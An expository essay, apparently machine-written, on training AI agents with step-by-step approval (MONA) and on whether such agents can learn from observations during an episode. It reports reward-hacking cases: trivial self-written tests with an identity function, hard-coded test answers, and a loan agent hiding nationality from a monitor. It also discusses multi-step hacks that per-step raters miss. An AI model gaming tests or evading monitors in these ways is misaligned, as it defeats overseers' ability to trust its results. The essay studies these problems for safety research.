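# Learning from observations during an episode instead of from outcome reward, when an agent is trained on approval of single steps

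## Training an agent on approval of single steps

Approval-based training is a family of proposals for teaching AI agents to carry out long tasks without rewarding them for results. An agent is a program, today usually a language model with tools, that works through a task by acting and reading what comes back. A rater, who may be a person, another model or a group, scores each step by how useful it looks for the rest of the task. The rater gives this score before anyone knows how the step turned out, and training adjusts the agent using only that score. This is meant to make the agent safer, because training does not reward it when a plan works for reasons the rater does not understand.

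Suppose a company asks an agent trained on approval of single steps to find out why its web shop has become slow and fix it. The agent can read server logs, run tests, email the hosting provider and change settings. The rater does not know the cause, and at the start neither does the agent. A critic will say that an agent trained only on the rater's approval can never know more than the rater, and so will fix only the faults the rater could have guessed. One reply is that the rater can see that reading the logs is a sensible first step without knowing the cause. The agent then reads them, finds that a disk is full, and uses that information to choose its next step. The question is whether this reply is correct and how widely it applies.

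### Reward, credit and myopia

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action based on its current situation. For a language model, the network's weights determine the policy, and the situation is the text in its input. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, during which the agent receives numerical rewards. A step ends when the environment or the rater responds, so it can be a single command or an hour's work.

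The reward that matters often comes late. If the shop is fast again after forty steps, which of the forty deserve the credit? Ordinary reinforcement learning lets every step share in whatever follows it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, write the objective in a form that comes to this: in state sᵢ, pick the action aᵢ that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[ γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … ]

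The first term is the reward for the present step. E is the average over the ways the episode might continue, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Outcome credit comes from the bracketed part, through which a good result at the end strengthens the earlier steps that led to it, even if no human could say why they helped.

Designers rarely write a reward that matches what they want, so an agent trained on outcome reward can score highly through behaviour they would reject. Researchers call this reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues worry most about multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent gets the high score only by combining two or more steps, so a rater who looks at each step separately may see nothing wrong.

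Myopic training removes the bracket. It sets γ to zero, and each step answers only for its own reward. Taken alone this would make a poor repairer of web shops, since reading a log fixes nothing and would earn nothing. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, therefore adds a second term:

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward the environment gives for this step. The approval term rᴬ is the rater's estimate of how much the step has improved the prospects for the rest of the episode. With this term, reading the logs can score well because the rater expects it to help. To train a language model this way, the developers run it through whole episodes, split the records into single steps, attach the approval to each step, and apply an ordinary training update to each one as if it were a separate episode. Late steps are still trained, but their scores are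 not credited to earlier steps.

Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in the blog post *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, distinguish "foresight-via-optimization", which comes from optimizing a step for the rewards that follow it, from "foresight-via-reward", which comes from a person scoring the step by its expected future use. MONA training gives an agent only the second kind. The rater can score a step by gut judgement, with a trained reward model, after hearing the agent explain itself, or even through a long research project. The rater doesn't have to be able to finish the task. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will usually be best to ask only how useful the step is, assuming the agent will carry on, because judging a plan is easier than making and executing one. The score must not depend on what actually happened after the step. When the researchers computed approval by playing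 the episode out with a frozen model, reward hacking came back.

### From approval-directed agents to MONA

The idea is about a decade older than its name. In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which take whatever action an overseer would rate most highly after thinking it over at length, instead of the action most likely to reach a goal. In 2022 the research organisation Ought made a related case for machine learning in general. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* recommends building systems from steps that people can understand and supervising those steps instead of the final result. Ought argued that the outcome of a thirty-year forecast or a policy decision arrives too late to train on, and that capable systems will eventually game any measure of outcomes. It credited most of this to Christiano and to Jonathan Uesato.

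Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took up the proposal in August 2022. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (Byrnes, 2023) describes Karnofsky's version, which Steven Byrnes wrote down a year later after a long exchange about what it meant. The agent thinks in isolation, with no live internet and nobody to talk to, and then proposes a step, such as sending a particular email. Occasionally, an auditor pauses the process and judges the proposal before anyone carries it out. That judgement updates only the thinking done since the previous step. If there is no audit, the email goes out and the agent deals with the reply. Byrnes stresses that the thinking may be opaque, so five hours of brainstorming that no human can follow still qualifies. On his reading, Ought's version relies much more on keeping such opaque stretches short. After the Google DeepMind team published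 its paper in 2025, with a formal statement and experiments, Byrnes added "MONA" to the post's title as another name for the same idea.

"Process supervision" also has a weaker meaning, which is scoring individual steps without limiting how far back each score affects training. Uesato and colleagues in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues in 2023, scored individual steps of mathematical reasoning. A developer can use such scores in ordinary reinforcement learning, where later scores still flow back to earlier steps. The agent then learns a process that looks good at every step and also earns a high reward at the end, which leaves plenty of room for multi-step hacks. MONA's protection depends as much on limiting how far back scores flow as on what the rater scores.

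Farquhar and colleagues make this point precise in their Theorem 3.1, which is about incentives. They draw training as a diagram, with arrows from each action to the states it affects and from states to rewards. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that variable, to a reward that counts in its objective. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths pass through every later state and reward. For a MONA agent, they pass only through the state its action directly affects, the immediate reward and the approval.

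In the web shop, training gives the agent no incentive to rig a speed test that it will face ten steps later, but also no incentive to be better informed by then. As far as the training objective is concerned, the agent will open the logs only because a rater approves of opening them.

The theorem is about the training objective, and a trained network may still do things that objective does not reward. The agent also still has an incentive to make a step look better than it is in order to win approval. There is also no proof that multi-step hacks will not occur. A harmful sequence might happen to consist of steps that each look best to the rater, or the model might have acquired its own goals and plan for them within a single step.

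### Two experiments, and what they leave untested

The main experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024. The researchers scored the ordinary agent and the MONA agent in the same way, so the only difference was how many earlier steps got credit for each score.

In the test-writing experiment, the agent receives a small Python problem in plain language. It first writes ten test cases, each an input with its correct output. A fixed language model scores these for validity and correctness but ignores how much of the problem they cover. The agent then writes the program, which is scored on the share of the agent's own tests that it passes, minus a small penalty for long code. Easy tests therefore make it easier to score well on the second step, and after about 500 training updates the ordinary agent was exploiting this heavily. Given a sorting problem, it wrote the same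 test ten times, with a list already in order, and then a function that returned its input unchanged. Its reward was high, but its programs did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. Over ten runs of each method, the MONA agent earned less reward but did better on the held-back tests. It did so without being told that coverage matters, because its test-writing step was not rewarded for the later gain from narrow tests.

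The loan experiment is similar. The agent summarises a synthetic loan application, while a monitor penalises any mention of the applicant's nationality. The agent then accepts or rejects the application from the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicts the "correct" decision and cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore be right about 70% of the time. The ordinary agent did better than that and hardly ever set off the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, so the summary was passing on nationality in a form the monitor missed. The MONA agent came close to 70%, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

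The results are clear, but the team designed the tasks to contain a hack, and their realism is limited. Each episode has two steps, and in the test-writing task the prompt told the model that it was a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit inside one step. In the blog post, the team reports that its agent sometimes wrote programs that checked for each known test and returned the stored answer.

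The experiments leave a larger gap for the slow web shop, because no environment in the main study contains a hidden fact that the agent could discover by investigating, such as by opening a log or emailing someone. In the test-writing task, the prompt contains the whole problem, and the only new material at the second step is the agent's own tests. In the loan task, the agent has less information at the second step than at the first, because the original application is gone. In the third environment, a small gridworld, the whole board is visible. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a MONA agent would learn to look for something its rater does not know, or use it well once found.

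The closest thing to a hidden fact was each bidder's private price limit in a two-bidder auction environment, which Farquhar and colleagues built but left out of the main study because the results were inconclusive. In some variants, the bidders could talk. Even a clear result would have helped little here, because the MONA bidders trained on one whole auction at a time, however many rounds it took. Anything a bidder learned from its rival during the bidding could therefore earn credit from that auction's outcome.

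### The cost in capability

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA agents will not learn strategies that nobody understands, whether harmful or excellent, and that almost by definition they collect less reward than agents with ordinary training. Their example is Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players took it for a blunder and recognized its brilliance only after the game. The researchers think such a move would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to get from MONA, since a rater would have marked it down. They also prove that an approval signal with perfect foresight would remove this disadvantage, but no human rater has perfect foresight.

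For that reason they advised against training the systems of early 2025 with MONA. Developers could still notice and patch reward hacking, the stakes were low, and they recommended trying better monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who cannot tolerate even rare disguised failures and do not trust the monitor to catch them all. Otherwise they meant the method for much more capable systems, whose plans people can no longer check.

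It is still unclear how much performance would be lost. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the gridworld's perfect approval signal with a trained classifier and saw no hacking, but the best run did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval. Heath's training runs were a tiny fraction of the original length, so the drop may be mostly due to too little training.

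Byrnes expects this training to limit powerful systems severely, possibly so much that they could do nothing significant. Byrnes thinks that the agent would not only miss brilliant moves that no rater would endorse, but would also be especially handicapped at choosing steps for the information they bring. The reply about the server logs assumes that the agent can choose steps this way.

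## Not knowing the facts and not knowing which plans work

The rater in the web shop does not know that the disk is full, and the agent can fix that by opening a log. But if the rater already knows the disk is full and favours restarting the server when the agent should delete old files, reading the log again won't help, because the rater is wrong about what works. The reply to the critic is appealing partly because the rater in its example lacks only a fact.

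A little notation keeps the two apart. Let h be a fact hidden from both the rater and the agent, such as the cause of an outage. Let o be everything they have seen so far in the episode, and P(h | o) the probability of h in the light of it. V(a, h) is how well step a would really turn out, on average, if h were true and the agent carried on sensibly afterwards. The rater has only an estimate of this, V̂(a, h), and scores a step by averaging the estimate over the possible facts:

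V̂(a | o) = Σₕ P(h | o) · V̂(a, h)

A rater who is ignorant only of facts has accurate estimates, so V̂ equals V, but has to spread probability over several values of h. This rater knows what to do in each situation but not which situation it is. A rater who is ignorant of plans may be certain of the true h and still have a V̂ that ranks a worse step above a better one. AlphaGo's Move 37 was close to a pure case of ignorance of plans, since the experts who misjudged it could see the whole board.

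### A service that is down

Suppose a service is down because of either a full disk (probability 0.6) or an expired certificate (probability 0.4). The right repair earns a reward of 1, while a wrong one earns 0 and ends the episode. Reading the log reveals the cause but reduces the reward by 0.1.

| Step | If the disk is full (0.6) | If the certificate has expired (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
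| Free up the disk | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Renew the certificate | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Read the log, then make the matching repair | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The best guess earns 0.6 and reading the log first earns 0.9, so the value of information is 0.3. A rater can work this out, and approve of reading the log, without knowing the true cause. The rater does have to know that the log will show the cause and which repair goes with each cause. Whether reading the log is worthwhile also depends on how unsure the rater is. If the disk were the cause 95% of the time, guessing would earn 0.95, which is more than the 0.9 from reading the log first.

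The whole 0.3 comes from the repair that follows. *Estimation and Control Using Sampling-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that in the standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information, the reward for being in a state of uncertainty is the average of the rewards in the possible states. The model therefore has no separate penalty for being unsure, and reading a log that could not change the choice of repair would lose 0.1.

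Engineers have long planned repairs this way. *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Breese and Heckerman, 2013), a Microsoft Research paper first presented in 1996, compares observations and repairs by their expected cost. Its program estimates the cost of starting repairs at once and the cost of making an observation first, such as checking the headlights of a car that won't start, allowing a different sequence of repairs for each possible result. It takes the next step with the lowest estimated cost, updates its probabilities and compares again.

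### A known cause and the wrong repair

Suppose the agent has opened the log and knows the cause, h. It can try repair X, which works with probability 0.2, or repair Y, which works with probability 0.8, independently of X. The rater prefers X, so an agent trained on the rater's approval chooses X. If it gets only one attempt, its expected reward is 0.2 instead of 0.8. Reading more logs wouldn't close that gap, because the agent already knows h.

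The picture changes if the agent can undo a failed repair and make a second attempt at a cost of 0.1. Starting with X, it succeeds at once 20% of the time, and otherwise pays 0.1 to try Y:

0.2 + 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.76

Starting with Y, it earns

0.8 + 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.82

Seeing X fail therefore lets the agent recover most of what it would have lost through the rater's mistake. For this, the agent had to see that the service was still down, and the rater had to think Y worth 0.1 once X had failed, but the rater didn't have to be better informed. A rater who gave Y only a 5% chance would not approve the second attempt, and the agent would be back at 0.2.

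The remaining loss is 0.06. Both orders get the service running 84% of the time, but an agent that starts with X makes a second attempt in 80% of outages, compared with 20% for an agent that starts with Y. Multiplying that difference of 0.6 by the penalty of 0.1 for a second attempt gives 0.06.

This loss recurs in every episode. The rater approved X before anyone saw it fail, and under step approval the failure does not lower that score. Training on the episode therefore strengthens the habit of starting with X. At the next outage the rater still prefers X and the agent still tries it first. Over a hundred outages, the habit loses the equivalent of six successful repairs. Outcome reward would remove the habit, because episodes that began with Y would earn more on average. Without outcome reward, someone has to remember what was learned after the episode ends.

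The 0.1 for reading the log also recurs in every outage, but no training method can remove it, because each outage has its own cause and someone has to read the log to find it. Y works more often than X across all outages, so an agent that rediscovers this each time incurs a loss it could have avoided by learning it once.

In a comment under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, a member of the team describes a milder version of the same thing. An agent is booking a restaurant table, and an inattentive rater approves a click on the "Menu" link. At the next step the rater sees what happened and approves going back, then approves the "Book" link. The commenter expects a "somewhat inefficient agent" that still gets the table. That seems right for lapses of attention, which a rater is unlikely to repeat straight away, but not for a settled preference for X, which will still be there in the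 next episode.

One of the MONA experiments isolates the problem of not knowing which plans work. Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to a perfect approval signal in the gridworld, where the agent sees everything. As the noise grew, the agent needed credit from more future steps to do the task well. Even with heavy noise, they could find a horizon at which the agent performed strongly without hacking, but it was longer than MONA's single step. Random noise is probably less harmful than a real rater's errors, which tend to be in the same direction each time.

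### Whether a plan works is also a question of fact

The notation makes the two kinds of ignorance look more separate than they are. Whether repair X will bring this server back today is an unknown fact about the server, and the agent can learn it by trying the repair. So h, which now contains only the cause, could also include a list of the repairs that would work today.

Reinforcement learning researchers distinguish problems in which the agent cannot see the current state from problems in which it does not know what its actions do. According to *Bayesian Policy Optimization for Model Uncertainty* (2018), the two differ in the source of the uncertainty, and any problem with unknown effects can be rewritten as one with a hidden state. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012) do this in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* by adding the history of the episode to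 the state. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a model whose "hyper-state" contains the physical state, a summary of what each action has led to so far, and a summary of which observations go with which states. An agent using that model can handle uncertainty about what is broken, what its repairs do and how to read the log with the same calculation.

The ignorance can still do harm after the rewriting. Guez and colleagues note that an agent that has to learn what its actions do can perform no better, on average, than one that knew from the start. Bayesian updating also only moves probability between possibilities already under consideration. If a rater has never thought of repair Y, watching X fail will not add Y to those possibilities.

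Trying X once shows whether it works today, but gives much weaker evidence of how often it works. A rater might be 90% sure that X is a good repair that succeeds 80% of the time, and see a 10% chance that it is a poor one that succeeds 20% of the time. After one failure, Bayes' rule lowers the 90% only to about 69%, so even a rater who learned from every outage might reasonably start with X again in the next outage.

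To judge how much observation can help, it is therefore more useful to ask whether the agent can find out what the rater doesn't know during the episode, with little effort, soon enough to act on it, and without doing anything it cannot undo. Knowing whether the rater lacks a fact or doesn't know which plan works isn't enough to tell how much observation will help.

### What an episode can test

The repair example shows roughly how much these conditions matter. In the table, the success rates stay at 0.2 and 0.8, and only the terms of the second attempt change. The agent skips that attempt if it isn't worth making.

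| Second attempt | X first | Y first | Loss from starting with X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 0.1, and the agent can always undo a failed repair | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| Costs 0.5, and the agent can always undo a failed repair | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Costs 0.1, and the agent can undo a failed repair half the time | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Impossible | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The rater's bad ranking hardly matters when attempts use few resources and can be undone. If each attempt uses resources worth half the value of the repair, or if the undo works only half the time, more than half of the original loss returns.

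Breese and Heckerman show that, for a device with a single fault, the troubleshooter can minimize expected cost by dividing the probability of each possible cause by the cost of checking it, then checking the causes from the highest ratio to the lowest. A rater who misjudges the probabilities will put the causes in the wrong order, but the agent will still reach the right repair if it can see when a repair has failed and no failed repair makes the device worse. Breese and Heckerman also include experiments in which the troubleshooter makes a change and then undoes it. If a computer cannot print over the network, the troubleshooter switches it to a local printer, sees what happens, switches it back and only then chooses a repair. Similarly, a doctor may ask a patient with headaches to change diet for a while.

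*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 90 outages in realistic cloud systems. The agents first submitted a diagnosis and then attempted a repair. After a correct diagnosis, the repair succeeded in 68% to 89% of runs, depending on the agent and on whether the researchers had added unrelated disturbances, so knowing the main fact did not always lead to a working repair. After a wrong diagnosis, the repair still succeeded in 22% to 62% of runs, although nobody told the agents that they were wrong. Some agents recognised a symptom and applied a standard remedy that happened to work. Others saw that the failure persisted, formed a new hypothesis and tried again. One agent, Stratus running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 3.82 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one.

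These figures don't isolate the effect of trying again, since a hard outage is likely to make both the diagnosis and the repair fail. The benchmark also didn't compare agents trained on step approval with others. It shows that trial and error can make up for a lot of what an agent doesn't know when the environment allows it. Stratus on Sonnet 4.6 had the highest repair rate, 78.5% without disturbances, which Clark and colleagues attribute to its ability to undo a failed repair and retry. But the same agent running on a weaker model, Kimi K2.5, repaired only 40.4%. After undoing a bad repair, the agent still has to come up with a better one.

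Agents also sometimes fail to look in the right place. In one of the outages, a disk intermittently returned read errors. In three runs each, Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling and never proposed the ordinary commands that check a disk. The agents could easily have found the disk errors, but they lacked a plan to look for them.

An attempt also has to produce a result that the agent can interpret correctly. Clark and colleagues report that in an older set of outage problems, restarting parts of the system in a loop could "solve" 8 of 18 repair tasks by clearing the alert while leaving the defect in place. An agent that took the cleared alert as proof of a repair would stop there. An agent can also mistake a success for a failure, because an error message does not always mean that an action failed. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic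 Failures* (2026) reports that agents that simply retried after an unclear error often repeated actions that had already succeeded. They did better when they checked the state of the external system before retrying.

Some repairs appear to work at first but don't last. An overloaded service can recover briefly and then collapse again, so the benchmark's own check has to continue after a repair to distinguish a lasting recovery from a temporary one. If the episode ends before the service collapses again, the agent wrongly learns that its repair worked.

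Reversibility is probably the hardest condition to meet outside a test environment. One commenter on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues suggested letting the overseer look at a bad result and roll the action back, if someone could build a way to do this. People have built this for cloud software. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, lists rollback among the recommended practices for agents, but the evidence for these practices is mainly from code repositories and testbeds. Restoring a setting also doesn't unsend an email or recover a customer's lost order.

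### A software bug, a drug trial and a company strategy

Fixing a software bug is close to the ideal case. The agent changes a line, runs the tests and has a result within minutes, and it can restore the old code from version control if the change was wrong. If the rater has poor intuitions about where the bug is, the agent will need some extra attempts but lose little else. However, the tests only catch problems they cover. Clark and colleagues cite a 2026 survey according to which 43% of code changes made by AI escape testing and cause problems in production. The agent also can't find out during the episode whether the design will still be easy to work with in two years, so it has to rely on the rater's judgement for that.

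Whether an agent can learn during an episode that a drug works depends on how long the episode is. Suppose the agent is treating one patient with a drug meant to prevent strokes. The result may take years, and if no stroke follows, the drug may have worked, or the patient might not have had one anyway. One patient isn't enough to tell, and the agent can't undo a serious side effect. A change of diet for headaches is much easier to test, because the headaches come often and the patient can go back to the old diet.

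If the episode is instead the whole development of the drug, the trial is a step that gathers information, like reading a log, but very expensive. A rater who doesn't know whether the drug works can still recognise a sound trial: random assignment, enough patients and a measure of success fixed in advance. The later decision about whether to treat people with the drug is then based on the trial's results. But the choice of compound and dose comes before the trial, and a developer can afford few such trials. A rater with bad judgement about compounds is like the rater who prefers X, except that second attempts are very expensive. Using earlier measurements, such as blood pressure, makes attempts cheaper but answers a somewhat different question.

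Observation helps least with a company strategy. Suppose the plan is to cut prices and win the market before a larger rival reacts. The result takes years to appear, and it also depends on the economy and everything else the company did. By then the rival has responded, and raising prices again does not restore the old situation. The agent can still test parts of the plan, for instance by cutting prices in one city for a month. It would learn whether customers there buy more, but little about how the rival will respond to a national cut, which the strategy depends on. On that question, observation adds little to the rater's judgement.

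## How an observation changes later steps without outcome reward

When an agent opens a log, the log becomes part of the input from which the agent chooses its next step, so the log can change that step. The log can also change how strongly training rewards the decision to open it. The reply to the critic depends only on the first effect, which step approval does not remove.

### The loop in the web shop

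The agent proposes reading the server log. The rater expects the log to narrow down the cause and gives this step a score of 0.8. The environment returns the log, which shows that the disk is full. The log joins the history, the record of everything the agent has done and seen in the episode. The agent receives the whole history when it chooses its next step, and it now proposes deleting old files. The rater has the same history, so the rater judges whether deleting files will help a machine with a full disk, rather than whether it might help a slow shop, and gives the step 0.9.

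A step ends when the log arrives, so the agent gets separate scores for reading the log and for reacting to it. If a developer let the agent read the log and make the repair in one step, a single score would have to cover both.

Write oₜ for the history before step t, aₜ for the step, and xₜ for what the environment returns. The history then grows by the rule oₜ₊₁ = (oₜ, aₜ, xₜ). Farquhar and colleagues trained their language models with policy gradients, a family of methods that in its simplest form moves the network's weights θ in the direction

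Σₜ wₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

Here π(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability that the policy takes step aₜ after history oₜ. The gradient ∇ is the direction to move the weights to make that step more likely, and wₜ determines how far they move. In MONA, wₜ is the step's immediate reward plus its approval, without the later rewards that ordinary reinforcement learning adds.

The log's text xₜ is part of every later history, so it affects which responses training strengthens and in which situations. It has no effect on wₜ, the weight on the decision to open the log, as long as the environment gives no immediate reward for what the log contains. Two invented episodes show the difference. In the right-hand column, the shop's recovery is worth 1 and γ is 1.

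| Step | Weight from step approval | Weight from outcome reward |
|---|---|---|
| Episode A: read the log, which shows a full disk | 0.8 | 1 |
| Episode A: delete old files, and the shop recovers | 0.9 | 1 |
| Episode B: read the log, which is empty | 0.8 | 0 |
| Episode B: restart the server, and the shop stays slow | 0.4 | 0 |

Under step approval, reading the log earns 0.8 in both episodes, although it helped in only one. Training strongly reinforces deleting files after the log shows a full disk, but only weakly reinforces restarting the server after an empty log. Over many episodes, the network learns which step to take after each finding.

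The separation isn't perfect, because one set of weights produces every step. An update that makes the agent more likely to delete files could also make it slightly more or less likely to open logs. But unlike outcome credit, these side effects don't systematically favour steps that led to good results.

### An email and its reply

Richard Ngo, whose criticism of myopic training Farquhar and colleagues cite, uses the example of an agent that sends an email. With myopic training, the rater has to decide immediately whether sending it was a good idea. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the rater can give a reward of zero and wait for the reply. When the reply makes it clearer how good the email was, the rater gives a high or low reward, and the algorithm assigns part of that reward to the earlier step of sending the email.

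Suppose the web shop's agent emails the hosting provider to ask whether it has limited the shop's traffic. The provider answers that it has, because the shop exceeded its monthly allowance, so the agent proposes buying a larger one. The reply served as an observation, and it would have led to the same proposal if the developers had frozen the agent's weights. If they also use the same reply to train the agent to send such emails more often, it becomes outcome reward.

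Now suppose the provider responds by suspending the account while it investigates. The agent can use the information in the reply to appeal, so the bad result still informs what it does next. But as with repair X, step approval doesn't discourage the agent from making the same mistake in the next episode. Ngo counts the loss of this lesson about sending emails as a loss of competitiveness, and that seems right.

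### Belief states

The standard mathematical model for this kind of problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent cannot see the state of the world, which may change with each step, but it receives observations that depend on that state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra set out the approach for AI researchers in an influential 1998 paper.

The latest observation is usually not enough to act on. If the agent frees up the disk and the shop is still slow, it sees the same thing it saw at the start. Only the earlier log and the failed repair distinguish the two situations. According to *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019), an agent in a POMDP generally needs its entire history of actions and observations to perform as well as possible, but it can summarise that history without loss as a belief state, which gives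 the probability of each possible state of the world given that history.

*A Model Approximation Scheme for Planning in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* gives the rule for updating a belief after a step and an observation. When the hidden fact h stays the same throughout the episode, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule:

new b(h) = k · P(x | h, a) · b(h)

The old belief b(h) is multiplied by the probability of seeing x if h were true, and k makes the results add up to 1.

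In the earlier outage, there was a 60% chance of a full disk and a 40% chance of an expired certificate. With a less reliable log, a full disk might produce a write error 90% of the time and an expired certificate 20% of the time. If the agent sees a write error, the probability of a full disk rises from 60% to about 87%, and if it sees none, the probability falls to about 16%. An agent that frees up the disk after a write error and otherwise renews the certificate makes the right repair 86% of the time, compared with 60% for the best guess without the log.

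This also answers the critic's claim that the agent can't know more than its rater. The probability that the agent makes repair a when the hidden fact is h is

P(a | h) = Σₓ P(x | h) · π(a | x)

The policy π is a rule for responding to logs and contains no information about today's outage, so a rater who has no idea what caused the outage can still endorse every part of it. The agent's actions are linked to the cause h because the environment generates the log x according to P(x | h). The agent therefore frees up the disk in 90% of the outages where the disk is full and in 20% of those where the certificate has expired. After training, it can do this with a log that no rater reads.

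A language model does not need to store a table of probabilities, since the whole history is in its input, but using that history perfectly is hard. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) notes that finding the exact best policy for a POMDP is PSPACE-hard when the number of steps is limited, which in practice makes large problems intractable, and undecidable when it is unlimited. Any trained network will therefore only approximate the best policy.

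### Learning to use observations from step labels

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a network can learn this kind of policy without any credit passing between steps. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer, or DPT, uses the same type of network as a language model. Each training example comes from a different task and has three parts: a set of past interactions with the task, a current situation and a label giving the best action in that situation. The interactions include the rewards that earlier actions received, but only as input. Training simply makes the labelled action more likely, as in

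loss = −Σⱼ log M(a* | s, Dⱼ)

where M is the network, a* the label, s the current situation and Dⱼ the first j interactions. After training, the researchers fix the weights and give the network a new task with an empty record. It acts, adds the result to the record and acts again.

The simplest test was a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses one of five arms and tries to collect as much reward as possible. Each arm gives a noisy reward around its own hidden average. DPT did about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling, two classical algorithms designed for the problem, although nobody had trained it to explore. UCB favours arms that could still turn out to be good. Thompson sampling draws one possible set of averages from its current belief and picks the arm that would be best if they were true.

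The resemblance to Thompson sampling has a mathematical explanation. The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often each label occurs among the tasks that fit the record:

M(a | s, D) = Σ_τ P(τ | D) · π*_τ(a | s)

Here τ is a possible task and π*_τ is the best policy for it. If the record leaves a 70% chance that arm 3 is the best, the network should choose arm 3 with probability 0.7, as Thompson sampling does. Lee and colleagues prove the equivalence for posterior sampling, a more general method. Their proof assumes that the network fits its training distribution exactly and, for tasks with several steps, that training is slightly modified.

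DPT also used observations well in Dark Room, a navigation task on a grid of 100 squares with an invisible goal. It received records of random wandering in rooms with goal locations it had not seen in training. The wandering had earned an average total reward of 1.1, and DPT earned 61.5. When the record included a visit to the goal, DPT went straight there.

Lee and colleagues got the labels for the bandit problem by calculating the best arm from the hidden averages. In a variant of Dark Room, they took labels from agents that they had trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 1,000 episodes in each of 80 rooms. This worked almost as well, but those agents had learned from outcome reward. DPT therefore shows that step labels can teach a network to respond to observations, but not that a rater who lacks the hidden fact can supply good enough labels. *Transformers as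 Decision Makers* (2023) presents a general framework that includes DPT as one case and treats the choice of expert who supplies the labels as separate. A rater could be that expert, but would have to judge each step from the history alone.

A rater who knows only what the agent knows would in one respect be a better teacher than a labeller who knows the fault. If the log is reliable, this rater can see that reading it first is worth 0.9 and guessing at most 0.6. A labeller who knows that the disk is full will label "free up the disk" as the best first step, and one who knows that the certificate has expired will label "renew the certificate", so neither will ever choose reading the log. A DPT that fitted these labels perfectly would free up the disk 60% of the time and renew the certificate 40% of the time, making the right repair in only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of outages. This is posterior sampling,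 which explores by acting on guesses. It works well for slot machines, because every pull is also an observation, but badly when the useful observation requires a step that an informed agent would skip.

### Copying an algorithm that learned from reward

A year earlier, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) had produced a similar ability with a different method in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. They ran ordinary reinforcement learning separately on many tasks and saved each learner's complete history. They then trained a transformer to predict the learner's next action from the history so far. Because the learner improves over the course of its history, the transformer has to model that improvement to predict well. On a new task, the transformer improves over successive episodes with its weights fixed, using the history of its own attempts. A version trained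 to copy only expert behaviour did much worse in their bandit test, which suggests that the histories need to include the learning process.

The transformer is trained only to imitate actions, so its objective contains no reward here either. But the histories came from algorithms that learned from outcome reward, so the data includes whatever those algorithms learned. If the learners in a web shop had gradually discovered how to rig the speed test, the transformer would learn to discover it too. Although algorithm distillation is good evidence that networks can learn from observations without changing their weights, it is poor evidence about approval as a substitute for outcomes.

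It also suggests a risk for step approval. A network that has learned to improve its results by reading its own record might do so within an episode, whatever signal it was trained on. Farquhar and colleagues mention this kind of learned optimization as one of Ngo's objections to myopic training.

### Later versions and what they need

DPT needs the best action for every training task, which is inconvenient in practice, and several newer methods remove this requirement. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trains on records of mediocre behaviour but gives more weight to the better actions. The weight is exp(A/η), where A estimates how much more total reward followed from the action than from the recorded policy's average behaviour, and η controls how sharply the weights differ. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) trains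 the network to estimate each action's value from rewards and transitions instead of imitating the action. Both methods bring back outcome credit, since they judge an action partly by the rewards that came later.

*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to step approval. In one of its methods, the network sees pairs of possible actions for each situation, with the preferred one marked, instead of rewards or best actions. This is true both in training and in the record it receives for a new task. In a simulated task where a robot hand had to reach an unknown target, this method beat DPT, which had full access to rewards and labels. In Dark Room, DPT was generally ahead, but the preference-trained network matched it when the record was of high quality. These results make it more plausible that comparative judgements of single steps contain enough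 information for this kind of learning. However, a program generated the preferences, and it favoured the action with the higher long-run value under the best policy for the hidden task. A human rater would not know that value.

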